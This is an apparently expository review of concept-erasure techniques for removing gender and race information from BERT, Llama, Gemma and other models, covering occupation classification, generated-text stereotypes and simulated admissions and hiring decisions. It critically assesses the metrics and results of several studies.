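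On ordinary BERT activations, removing one direction cut the accuracy of a gender probe from 99.3 to 52.5 per cent and G from 0.145 to 0.109. On activations from a BERT model trained further on the occupation task, probe accuracy fell from 96.9 to 54.6 per cent, close to the 53.5 per cent from always guessing the more common gender. But G fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, a drop smaller than the typical variation between runs (0.011). Removing 100 directions instead of one made little difference.

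A plausible reason is that this erasure came too late in the network. By its last layer, a network trained to predict occupations has already largely separated surgeons from nurses. If gender influenced that separation, the activation for a female surgeon's biography may already resemble one for a nurse's, and deleting the gender direction then does not reverse this.

| Method and activations | Last layer retrained? | G before | G after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
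|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, word lists | Yes | 0.203 | 0.124 | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Nullspace projection, averaged word vectors | Yes | 0.184 | 0.089 | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Nullspace projection, BERT | Yes | 0.184 | 0.095 | 80.9% | 75.2% |
| LEACE, BERT | No | 0.198 | 0.084 | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| LEACE, BERT | Yes | 0.198 | 0.158 | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| R-LACE (one direction), BERT | Yes | 0.145 | 0.109 | 79.1% | 78.9% |
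| R-LACE (one direction), BERT trained on occupations | Yes | 0.123 | 0.117 | 85.1% | 85.1% |

The starting values for BERT differ because the research teams set up their classifiers differently, so the change within each row is more informative than the final values.

According to *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), earlier work found only a weak or inconsistent relation between bias inside a model and bias in its decisions. The studies it cites include two from 2022, *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by Ryan Steed and colleagues and a study by Hadas Orgad and colleagues.

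### How a classifier can recover what no linear probe can read

Ravfogel and colleagues also found an error in the reasoning behind retraining only the last layer. Each occupation's score is a linear function of the activation, but choosing the highest-scoring occupation is not linear.

Suppose that a biography has an activation (x, y), and that there are four equally large clusters. Men are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both genders average (0, 0), so LEACE finds nothing to erase, and a linear probe trained in the usual way gives both entries a weight of zero. A classifier now chooses among four occupations by computing these scores:

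| Cluster | x + y | −x + y | −x − y | x − y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men at (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | First |
| Women at (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Second |
| Men at (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Third |
| Women at (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Fourth |

The classifier assigns all the men to the first and third occupations and all the women to the second and fourth. The predicted occupation therefore reveals a person's gender, although no linear probe could detect it.

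To test whether real activations allow this, Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to BERT activations of the biographies. They then trained classifiers to sort the people into groups that revealed as much as possible about their gender. Four to eight groups were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. This is a worst case, since occupation classifiers aren't trained to reveal gender. Ordinary classifiers trained to separate pairs of professions made predictions that revealed much less about it.

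When a linear classifier has only two possible decisions, it must accept men and women at similar rates if no linear classifier can guess gender much better than chance. Suppose there are equally many men and women, and no linear classifier can guess gender with an accuracy above ½ + ε. If a linear yes-or-no classifier's acceptance rate is higher for men than for women by Δ, then guessing "man" for everyone it accepts and "woman" for everyone it rejects would be right ½ + Δ/2 of the time. So Δ can be at most 2ε.

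This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the best linear classifier, so equal means are not enough. In the example above, a classifier that accepts everyone with x + y greater than 1 accepts half the men and none of the women, even though the average score is zero for both. The guarantee covers how often each gender is accepted, not the gap in true positive rates.

### Why even total erasure can leave a gap

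An eraser that removed every trace of gender, linear or not, would make the predictions independent of gender, but it might still not close the gap in true positive rates.

Suppose that 50 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women in a dataset hold some occupation. Let t be the true positive rate. Let f be the false positive rate, the share of people outside the occupation whom the classifier wrongly places in it. If t and f are the same for men and women, the classifier assigns the occupation to these shares:

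men: 0.5t + 0.5f
women: 0.1t + 0.9f

Independence requires equal shares, so 0.4t = 0.4f and t = f. The classifier would then pick people in the occupation at the same rate as people outside it, which would make it useless.

A useful classifier must therefore have a gap between the genders in at least one of the rates. If it keeps the false positive rate at 2 per cent for both genders and finds every woman in the occupation, it assigns the occupation to 0.1 + 0.018, or 11.8 per cent, of women. It can then assign the occupation to only 11.8 per cent of men, so it finds at most 21.6 per cent of the men who hold it, a gap of at least 78 points in favour of women. If it instead finds 80 per cent of both the men and the women in the occupation, it must wrongly assign the occupation to at least 36 per cent of the women outside it.

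In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result and one for linear erasure. Let β be the proportion of men who are in the occupation minus the proportion of women who are, here 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Let d be how much higher people in the occupation score on average than people outside it, and suppose d is the same for both genders. The average score of all men is then 0.5d above that of men outside the occupation, and the average score of all women is 0.1d above that of women outside it. LEACE makes the overall averages for men and women equal, so men must score βd lower than women of the same occupational status. The edit therefore penalises the group in which the occupation is more common.

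He and colleagues observed such a reversal in chest X-rays. They trained a linear classifier to detect a collapsed lung and erased the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. Before erasure, the classifier separated treated cases from healthy lungs without a tube with an AUC of 0.949, and untreated cases with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, the AUCs fell to 0.614 and 0.808, so treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones.

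In the biographies this forced penalty is much smaller. Apart from professors, the average occupation contains only 2.6 per cent of the people, so the share of all men who work in it and the share of all women who do usually differ by a few percentage points. The gap of 0.158 that remained after LEACE and retraining therefore probably comes mostly from differences between men's and women's biographies within the same occupation, such as the ones De-Arteaga and colleagues found after scrubbing.

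### Erasing within each occupation

LEACE does not directly address those differences, because equalising the means across the whole dataset does not necessarily equalise them among surgeons. He and colleagues proved that when the attribute and the task label are associated, no edit can equalise the means both overall and within each task class without destroying the linear signal for the task.

Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each class but leaves the overall difference that follows from the association. Fitting it requires labels for both the task and the attribute, but the same formula then applies to every activation, so the user need not know a person's occupation. In the X-rays, LEACE reduced the linear classifier's overall AUC from 0.907 to 0.731, while TC-LEACE reduced it only to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could detect the tube about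 equally well after either edit (0.767 with TC-LEACE and 0.771 with LEACE, compared with 0.870 before any edit).

He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photographs of celebrities. TC-LEACE preserved more of the task signal than LEACE mainly for the most strongly associated pairs, and its average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

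In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues applied the same idea by training each gender classifier within a single occupation. This may help explain why their gap for BERT stayed at 0.095 after retraining, while the gap after LEACE rose back to 0.158. But they also removed up to 300 directions, while LEACE removes one, and they lost more accuracy, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

It is still unclear whether TC-LEACE removes bias from hiring decisions. He et al. measured how well classifiers could predict the attribute and perform the task, rather than gaps in decisions about people. Equal group means within each occupation are also only a linear counterpart of equal error rates and don't guarantee them, because two groups can have the same average score and still pass a threshold at different rates.

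### Nonlinear and task-preserving erasure

Linear erasure methods leave a lot of information that other classifiers can still detect. In the celebrity photographs, a linear probe reached an AUC of only about 0.54 to 0.55 on new images after LEACE, while a combination of probes that included a small neural network reached about 0.86 to 0.90 when it was also given the task label.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends nullspace projection to neural-network probes. Such a probe has no single direction w to project out, so the method uses the probe's gradient at each activation, which gives the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. The method moves the activation along that direction towards the probe's decision boundary, then trains a new probe and repeats the process.

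Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead look for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations the same for men and women, not just the average. They use a measure of similarity that declines with distance, and compare its average for pairs of men, pairs of women, and mixed pairs. If the distributions are identical, the three averages are equal. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer loses more of the other information.

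They tested the method on the biographies and on tweets, and report that it made downstream classifiers fairer with a moderate loss of performance. Their evaluation therefore covers classifiers' decisions as well as probes. But matching the distributions perfectly would make the predictions independent of gender. By the argument above, that can itself create a gap in true positive rates wherever men and women hold an occupation at different rates.

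Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to remove a concept without losing information relevant to the task. Their method, SPLICE, equalises the group means as LEACE does, but also keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label exactly the same. On the biographies, they predicted whether someone was a professor and varied how strongly that was associated with gender in the training data. They report that fairness improved when the association was strong, measuring it as the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and professor or non-professor. This measure is based on the classifier's decisions, but it can improve without the gap in true positive rates closing.

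They also proved that this extra requirement makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. SPLICE, LEACE and plain projection along the difference in means all delete the same direction and differ only in what they put in its place. This replacement is a linear function of the rest of the activation, so a retrained classifier can compute it from what remains and make the same predictions. Consistent with this, linear classifiers retrained after SPLICE and after LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUC in X-ray experiments by He and colleagues.

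The choice of eraser does matter when nobody retrains the model, as is normal with a large language model. *LEACE* tests this case by erasing part-of-speech information, rather than gender, from LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. It erases at every layer, starting from the first, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. The error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores the correlations between entries raised the error to 3.24. Much of the extra error came from damage to other information, so the older method alone would have overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

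## Gender stereotypes about professions in generated text

An occupation classifier assigns a label to a biography, whereas a chat model generates text and can add a gender that the prompt doesn't specify. When it continues the sentence "My friend is a nurse", it will usually make the friend a woman. In this setting, nobody retrains the final layer after the erasure, so the erasure has to work with the existing one.

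In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) removed most of this stereotyping from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by deleting a gender direction. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried a more selective deletion in Google's Gemma-2-9B to test whether a model can lose its stereotypes about professions and still recognise which names usually belong to women.

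### Scoring the gender that a model supplies

Bouchouchi and colleagues combined 14 professions with six neutral ways of referring to a person, such as "My friend" and "Someone I know". The model continued each sentence ten times, which gave 60 completions per profession. A larger Llama model labelled every completion as female, male or neutral. It was instructed to rely on explicit words such as "she" or "father" and not to guess from names or jobs.

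If a profession e has F female, M male and N neutral completions, its bias is

bias(e) = (F − M) / (F + M + N)

This runs from −1 (always male) to 1 (always female). Electricians scored −0.90. The *polarisation score* then measures how far apart the professions lie:

polarisation = average over all professions of |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

μ is the average bias across all professions. Subtracting it prevents a model from scoring highly just because it writes "he" by default. But it also means a model that made every nurse and every electrician a man would score 0.

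A model that wrote only neutral text would score 0 too. Bouchouchi and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they define bias as a marked preference for one gender and treat writing neutral text as a separate matter of following instructions. A low score therefore shows that the model no longer treats professions differently, but it doesn't show what the model writes instead.

### Deleting the direction at every layer

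To find the gender direction, the team took pairs such as woman–man and she–he and averaged the differences between their activations at each layer. They then gave less weight to entries in this average on which the pairs disagreed. They did not use any of the professions to compute the direction, so it represents gender in general.

Professions nearer the female end of this direction also got more female completions, and the correlation was high from the earliest layers on. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found no consistent correlation of this kind for word vectors. To test whether the model uses the direction, Bouchouchi and colleagues projected it out of the activation of every token, or piece of text, at every layer. Each layer had its own direction, so a later layer could not simply restore what an earlier edit had removed.

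Polarisation for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08 in text the model wrote, a much larger effect than most of the erasures from biographies achieved.

Two checks are missing. First, the team did not delete random directions and measure polarisation again. They compared the gender direction with 200 random ones, but only to judge how widely the professions were spread along it. This omission is probably the less serious of the two, because one random direction is a tiny part of an activation with thousands of entries, and deleting random directions did no measurable harm in the part-of-speech experiment with LLaMA-7B.

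They also report no test of whether the edited model still wrote fluently. They tested general knowledge and instruction-following in the original and fine-tuned models, but report no such tests for a model with the direction deleted. If the edit had made the model ramble or repeat itself, the judge would have labelled the text neutral, and polarisation would have fallen. This is a realistic concern, because Gemma-3 stopped giving valid answers when Karvonen and Marks applied plain zeroing to it. Separate counts of female, male and neutral completions after the deletion would help settle the matter, but the team reports only the combined score.

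### One layer and another way of finding the direction

Deleting a direction from the same Llama model can also do very little to reduce bias. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, deleted a gender direction at only one layer in each of eight models. They gave the models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence indicated. Their bias score is the root mean square of the difference between the probabilities of a female and a male answer.

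Deleting the direction found with the ordinary difference in means reduced the score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 0.65 to 0.60. Cyberey and colleagues then computed their own direction by measuring activations relative to the average for neutral sentences and giving more weight to sentences on which the model leaned strongly towards one gender. Deleting this direction reduced the score to 0.32. The choice of direction mattered less in Mistral-Nemo-12B, where the score fell from 0.65 to 0.08 and 0.02.

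A direction found on one kind of text may also need adjusting for another. In Qwen-1.8B, Cyberey and colleagues applied their direction to sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. Most of these sentences lay on the female side of zero even when the model favoured "he", so deleting the direction undercorrected the male bias. The deletion worked better once they measured activations relative to the average of the new sentences. The affine edit addresses the same problem.

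They also asked the model what people with various first names do for a living in different industries. Before the edit, the largest gaps between men's and women's names were for "software engineer", "product manager", "nurse" and "doctor". The edit, again with the adjusted zero point, narrowed most of the gaps.

The scores from the first task are a flawed measure of bias, however, because many of its sentences contained words that define a person's gender, so "female" was sometimes the right answer. A score of 0.02 means Mistral-Nemo had almost no preference even for those sentences. The edit removed the model's ability to report a stated gender, and this loss lowered the score just as a reduction in bias would.

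### Recognising a group and stereotyping it

A model stereotypes when it infers a person's gender from text that leaves it open, which is different from recognising gender that the text establishes. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates the difference with two openings. "The king laughed because" should lead to "he", whereas "The salesperson laughed because" should make "he" and "she" about equally likely. A translator into German needs to recognise established gender, because German has different words for a male and a female doctor.

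Bouchouchi and colleagues tested only openings of the second kind. They derived the bias direction from words like "he" and "she", so deleting it everywhere could well have damaged recognition too. Testing continuations of "My sister is a nurse" would have shown whether it did.

Other experiments on Llama models suggest that the two abilities overlap. Limisiewicz and colleagues used words that human annotators had given two scores from −1 (female) to 1 (male), one for factual gender (the gender the word means) and one for stereotype. They fitted the model's preference for "he" over "she" as a weighted sum of the two scores. In the unedited Llama 3 8B, the weight was 0.262 for stereotype and 0.333 for factual gender.

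Editing the model's parameters with a method based on LEACE reduced these weights to 0.084 and 0.157, so the model lost about two-thirds of its stereotyping and half of its recognition of factual gender. A version designed to protect factual gender kept more of both, with weights of 0.140 and 0.209. When Limisiewicz and colleagues applied this version to a larger Llama 2 model, it removed about 99 per cent of the linear association between the edited layers and the stereotype, and 54 to 69 per cent of the association with factual gender.

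Holstege and colleagues ran a similar test on the last layer of Llama 3 8B. Before any edit, moving a word one point towards "male" on the stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98, and moving it one point on the factual scale multiplied them by 19.02. LEACE reduced the stereotype multiplier to 0.88, close to 1, which would mean no effect, but also reduced the factual multiplier to 7.68. SPLICE, their method for protecting task information, reduced the stereotype multiplier to 0.82 and the factual multiplier only to 13.43. A careful choice of edit can therefore preserve some of the model's ability to recognise factual gender, though in the two Llama 2 models SPLICE made factual gender more influential than it was before the edit.

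A model may also become more biased as it recognises a group less. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) describes a word-association test in which a model assigns "black" or "white" to negative words. An unbiased model would choose each about half the time. The base model chose "black" in 64.1 per cent of cases, and a version trained to behave safely chose it in 91.4 per cent. The trained version seemed to read the two words as colours rather than races, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias did not apply. When the prompts included racially distinctive names, its rate was 38.5 per cent.

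### Fine-tuning changed the text more than the activations

Bouchouchi and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on more than 12,000 examples adapted from bias tests. The bias for electricians shrank from −0.90 to −0.17, and more of the completions were neutral. The professions still lay significantly further apart along the gender direction than along random ones, although less far than before. Their order barely changed, and their positions in the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's bias about as well as their original positions had.

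When an added instruction encouraged stereotyped descriptions, polarisation in the fine-tuned model rose to 0.39, and deleting the direction cut it to 0.11. The team concludes that fine-tuning controls the expression of the bias without removing the associations behind it. This rise is limited evidence for that conclusion, because a model can encode which jobs people associate with women, and reproduce those associations on request, without their affecting its ordinary answers.

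Results from two more realistic tasks are more informative, because those prompts did not ask for stereotypes. One task was to write short reading texts for English learners, for example about a librarian or a nurse. Fine-tuning lowered polarisation on this task from 0.28 to 0.08. In the published samples, the original model introduced a librarian called Emily, whereas the fine-tuned model explained what a librarian does and then used "they", which may partly explain the drop.

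The other task was to write bedtime stories, and fine-tuning did not reduce polarisation in them. A story usually needs a particular character, which makes gender harder to avoid, and in the sample story the fine-tuned model's nurse was a woman called Emma. Deleting the direction did reduce polarisation, both in the original model and in the fine-tuned model with the added instruction, though the questions about fluency apply to the stories too.

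### Choosing features by influence or by correlation

Shan and Mueller measured both recognition and stereotyping. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each. For names, the label was a gender or one of four races, and these labels could be right or wrong. For 41 professions, such as nurse, sheriff and accountant, the model had to choose a gender or a race even though the word did not determine one. In a fifth task, it assigned each profession a level of education.

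They measured stereotyping by how far the labels for a profession departed from a reference distribution:

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) log (P(c)/R(c))

P(c) is the share of answers that gave label c, and R(c) is the reference share. For gender and race, the reference gave every label an equal share, and for education it was official American data on workers in each profession. The published values imply base-2 logarithms, so a profession that always got the same gender would score 1, and one that always got the same race would score 2.

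They looked for features to remove with a sparse autoencoder and ranked them in two ways. *Attribution* estimates how much a feature influences the answer:

effect of feature f = log p(answer) − log p(answer with f set to 0)

Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so Shan and Mueller approximated it from gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each feature. *Correlation* measures how closely a feature's activity tracks a label such as "Female", whether or not the feature influences the choice. Shan and Mueller set the top 100 features in each layer to zero at the end of each name or profession, just before the model wrote the label.

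| Features removed | Ranked by | Correct labels for names | KL for professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gender) | | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender, found with names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender, found with names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender, found with professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender, found with professions | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |
| None (race) | | 94.9% | 0.910 |
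| Race, found with names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race, found with names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race, found with professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race, found with professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| None (education) | | | 1.692 |
| Education, found with professions | Attribution | | 2.969 |
| Education, found with professions | Correlation | | 1.172 |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms. Their strongest evidence is for race, where the measure of stereotyping fell by 34 per cent and accuracy fell by only two points. Even for race, the effect varied by profession. The labels for engineers and sheriffs became much more balanced, while those for janitors and carpenters became more skewed.

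For gender, the model kept its ability to recognise names, but also nearly all of its stereotypes. The best result in the table is a fall of 6 per cent, from 0.686 to 0.644, and most professions did not change. Shan and Mueller report falls of 0.59 for cooks and 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors. Averaged over all 41 professions, these three falls account for 0.041 of the 0.042 improvement. An edit that changes the stereotypes so little would probably leave recognition intact.

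Shan and Mueller got a more favourable result in a second test, which used 720 sentences where the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. In 240 of them, the pronoun went against the majority gender of the occupation. Removing the gender features found by attribution with professions raised accuracy on these from 69.6 to 79.6 per cent. Judging from the overall averages, accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82 or 83 per cent, so the edit mainly reduced errors that followed the stereotype. But removing features found by correlation raised accuracy on the 240 sentences nearly as much, to 78.6 per cent, so it is doubtful that the gain depended on finding the most influential features.

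The result for race also depended on the form of the prompt. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, removing any of the sets of race features that Shan and Mueller tested made the profession labels more skewed and lowered accuracy on names.

### Why removing education features increased the bias

Removing influential features made the education labels 75 per cent worse by the same measure. Shan and Mueller call the cause *prior collapse*. Without the features that helped it distinguish professions, the model defaulted to a bachelor's degree, which they believe was the most common answer in its training data.

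Before the removal, the model answered "Bachelor" for teachers in 75 per cent of cases and "Master" in 25 per cent. Afterwards it always answered "Bachelor". For counsellors, it answered "Master" in 75 per cent of cases before the removal. Afterwards it answered "Bachelor" in 86 per cent and "High school" in the rest.

Removing correlated features instead spread the answers out and reduced the distance from the official data by 31 per cent on average. For teachers, the answers were now 50 per cent "Master", 38 per cent "Bachelor" and 12 per cent "High school". Some of the changes were doubtful. For lawyers, the answer had always been "Doctoral", but afterwards 29 per cent of the answers were "Bachelor", although practising law in the United States normally requires a further degree.

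Unlike gender and race, education can be partly inferred from a person's profession. A model that loses all information about the profession can look fair on gender, because the ideal there is the same even split for every profession, but the same loss causes errors on education. The gender and race scores therefore can't distinguish a model that has stopped stereotyping from one that ignores the profession altogether.

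### One gender direction or many features?

When Bouchouchi and colleagues deleted gender as a whole from Llama, stereotypes about professions largely disappeared from the score, which suggests that the stereotypes depend on the model's general representation of gender. Shan and Mueller's results suggest that some of the stereotype in Gemma depends on features that the model does not need for recognising names.

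Both could be true if the word "nurse" activates features that move the activation towards "female" and a woman's name does so through other features. Removing the features activated by "nurse" would then weaken the stereotype without changing the effect of names, while deleting the shared direction would block both effects. Neither team tested this directly, since Bouchouchi and colleagues did not measure recognition and Shan and Mueller did not delete a whole direction.

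The features that Shan and Mueller removed may also be less specific than this account requires. The most influential ones responded to dates, numbers, technical terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller interpret these as signs of formal language, which the model has learned to associate with competence and, through competence, with particular groups. But their prompts required a strictly formatted list, and features for code and symbols may simply help the model produce one.

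Two other results fit this simpler explanation. First, removing influential features made the formatting of the answers messier and raised their perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text. Perplexity rose by 30 per cent on average, and by 70.5 per cent for the gender features found with professions. (It rose by only 3.4 per cent for the race features found with names, which strengthens the race result.) Second, removing the influential *education* features reduced the gender measure to 0.619, a larger reduction than removing any set chosen for gender produced. Shan and Mueller did not test the removal of a random set of features, which would have shown how much of this any comparable disturbance causes.

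Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, found direct evidence that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B handles gender stereotypes and factual gender with overlapping connections. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of connections that can reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. The circuit for guessing gender from a stereotyped description also fully reproduced the model's performance at stating gender from a pronoun.

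They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to the stereotyped guesses. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7 to 47.0 per cent, but the probability of the correct answer on factual prompts also fell, from 91.5 to 79.9 per cent. The model had previously preferred the correct gender on every factual prompt, but now failed to on about one in ten. On the stereotyped prompts, it mostly shifted to neutral words such as "person" and "they" rather than to the opposite gender. Veloso and Schütze warn that these results would look like successful debiasing in a test containing only stereotyped prompts.

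Individual features may also be specific to one kind of stereotype. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) removed single sparse autoencoder features from three models and measured stereotypes about age, disability, gender and other categories. No feature had a stable effect across categories. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their criterion compares the variation in a feature's effect with the effect's average size, and small, noisy effects will nearly always fail it.

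The direction of the effects was also hard to predict. Tumurchuluun and colleagues chose features that responded differently to stereotyped and other answers, yet in Gemma-2-9B only 58 per cent of the removals reduced bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one set of features to reduce disability stereotypes strengthened those stereotypes on average. Neither a feature's layer nor the words most closely aligned with it were useful for predicting whether its removal would increase or reduce bias.

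## Race in simulated admissions and hiring decisions

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studies how race affects the decisions of two small chat models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered "Yes" or "No" about invented applicants to universities and jobs. Nguyen and Tan searched for the part of an activation that changes the model's decision when an applicant's name changes. Bouchouchi and colleagues instead found their gender direction by comparing activations, and Shan and Mueller ranked features one at a time.

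### Applicants who differ only in name

Each admissions profile listed one of 20 American universities and the applicant's name, grade average, number of campus clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. Hiring profiles covered 40 jobs and listed years of experience, highest degree and number of referrals. Nguyen and Tan drew the qualifications at random, independently of the name, so the racial groups were equally qualified on average and no qualification could be a proxy for race.

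The names, such as Connor, Lakesha, Diego and Reina, came from four lists of 100, one each for White, Black, Latino and Asian applicants. Three of the lists came from an earlier study of hiring, and GPT-4 generated the Asian one. Some of the Asian names had two parts, such as Li Wei, while the other lists contained only single names, so the lists differed in the form of the names as well as in the race they suggested.

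Gemma admitted 62 per cent of White applicants, 58 per cent of Asian, 51.75 per cent of Latino and 49.75 per cent of Black applicants. Nguyen and Tan looked for prompts that produced different decisions by race, so these figures are weak evidence of how biased such models usually are. The direction of the bias is also atypical of current models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that the models favoured Black and female candidates and penalised disabled ones.

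To measure the bias, Nguyen and Tan submitted each set of qualifications with a name from each of the four groups. Counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, they computed

BiasScore = 100 × average over profiles of σ(the four decisions)

where σ is the standard deviation. If all four decisions agree, σ is 0. If one differs from the other three, σ is √(¼ × ¾), or 0.433, and if they split two against two, it is 0.5. The score therefore runs from 0 to 50. Gemma scored 13.54 in admissions, which means that the name changed the outcome for somewhere between 27 and 31 per cent of profiles.

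The score is the same whichever group benefits, and it includes inconsistencies that have little to do with race. Llama scored 14.20 in admissions, slightly more than Gemma, although its acceptance rates for the four groups ranged only from 50.5 to 56 per cent. Much of its score must come from differences that cancel out over many profiles, as many of the flips in the emergency-department cases did.

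### Training a subspace to act like a change of name

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the search method, *distributed alignment search*. As Nguyen and Tan applied it, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on two profiles, a target and a source, and record the activation H of each at one layer, at the last token of the prompt.
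2. Choose a candidate subspace R. Replace the part of the target's activation that lies in R with the source's part, and keep the rest: H' = P⊥H(target) + P·H(source). P projects onto R, and P⊥ projects onto everything at right angles to it.
3. Let the model finish its answer from H'.
4. Compare this answer with the one the model gives when the source's name simply replaces the target's name in the text.
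5. Adjust R so that the two answers agree more often, and repeat over many pairs. The model itself stays fixed.

In one published pair, Gemma rejected Gustavo, who had a grade average of 3.69 and seven clubs, but accepted the same profile under the name Mei. The source profile for Mei had an average of only 1.73, two clubs and no strong recommendation letters. Swapping in the source profile's grades would hardly help Gustavo, so the subspace has to carry something about the name to turn the "No" into a "Yes".

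In the worked example with h1 and h2, this search would choose the h1 axis. Swapping h1 between two average members of the groups changes the score by 2, as changing the name does. Swapping along the difference in means changes the score by 3, because it also swaps h2.

*Interchange accuracy* is the share of new test pairs for which the swap gives the same answer as the change of name. Nguyen and Tan balanced the pairs so that chance was about 50 per cent. In Gemma, accuracy was near chance in the earliest layers. It reached 85 per cent at layer 10 of 18 for admissions and 84 per cent at layer 12 for hiring. It reached only 66 per cent at the last token of the name itself, perhaps because names of different lengths did not line up.

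An accuracy of 85 per cent shows that the subspace can change decisions much as a name does, but not that it represents race, since the training used names and decisions without racial labels. The subspace could also carry the gender or social class that a name suggests. Because the last token comes just before the answer, the subspace might represent only the name's effect on whether the model answers "Yes" or "No".

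The swap can also create activations that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found this with several common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. Such activations are often harmless, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a trained swap can work through a normally inactive pathway.

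The subspace was also large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. The averages of four groups can differ along at most three dimensions, so removing all linear information about race would take no more than three. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces reduced bias better but needed more training examples, and these sizes worked best for them. A subspace this large very probably also contains information about grades and experience.

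### Averaging, projection and a perfect score for rejecting everyone

Nguyen and Tan tried two ways of removing the information in the subspace. *Race averaging* sets every applicant's value along each of the 500 dimensions to the average over applicants of all races. *Race projection* sets those values to zero. These are the many-dimensional versions of the affine edit and plain projection, so their results differ only by a constant.

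The researchers also deleted 500 random dimensions. In a fourth edit, they replaced the whole activation at the last token with an average activation.

| Edit to Gemma | BiasScore | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions: none | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Race averaging | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
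| Race projection | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
| Random projection | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full averaging | 11.94 | 56.50% | 48.00% | 52.50% | 61.25% |
| Hiring: none | 8.55 | 63.75% | 62.00% | 62.25% | 69.50% |
| Race averaging | 5.31 | 66.00% | 67.50% | 67.25% | 66.00% |
| Race projection | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random projection | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full averaging | 29.30 | 44.50% | 37.25% | 47.00% | 33.50% |

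In admissions, both race edits clearly reduced the bias. Projection worked better, but it changed the overall acceptance rate by 7.56 points, compared with 5 points for averaging. Averaging overshot, moving White applicants from 12.25 points ahead of Black applicants to 5.25 points behind.

In hiring, averaging brought the four acceptance rates within 1.5 points of each other, but projection made Gemma reject everyone. This made the model useless, but it received a perfect BiasScore because the four acceptance rates were all zero and so had a standard deviation of zero. Deleting random dimensions had the same result in both tasks, so a ranking by BiasScore alone would place it first in the table for admissions and tied for first in hiring.

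The constant explains how averaging can work where projection fails. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averaging deletes the information that varies between inputs and preserves what they have in common. Zeroing deletes both, and it broke Gemma-3 models when Karvonen and Marks tried it. The common part of the hiring activations evidently included something Gemma's "Yes" answers depended on.

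A low acceptance rate can distort BiasScore even when the model accepts a few applicants. If the model accepts a small share a of all applicants, BiasScore is highest when it accepts no profile under more than one name. A share 4a of the profiles then has a σ of 0.433, so BiasScore cannot exceed about 173a.

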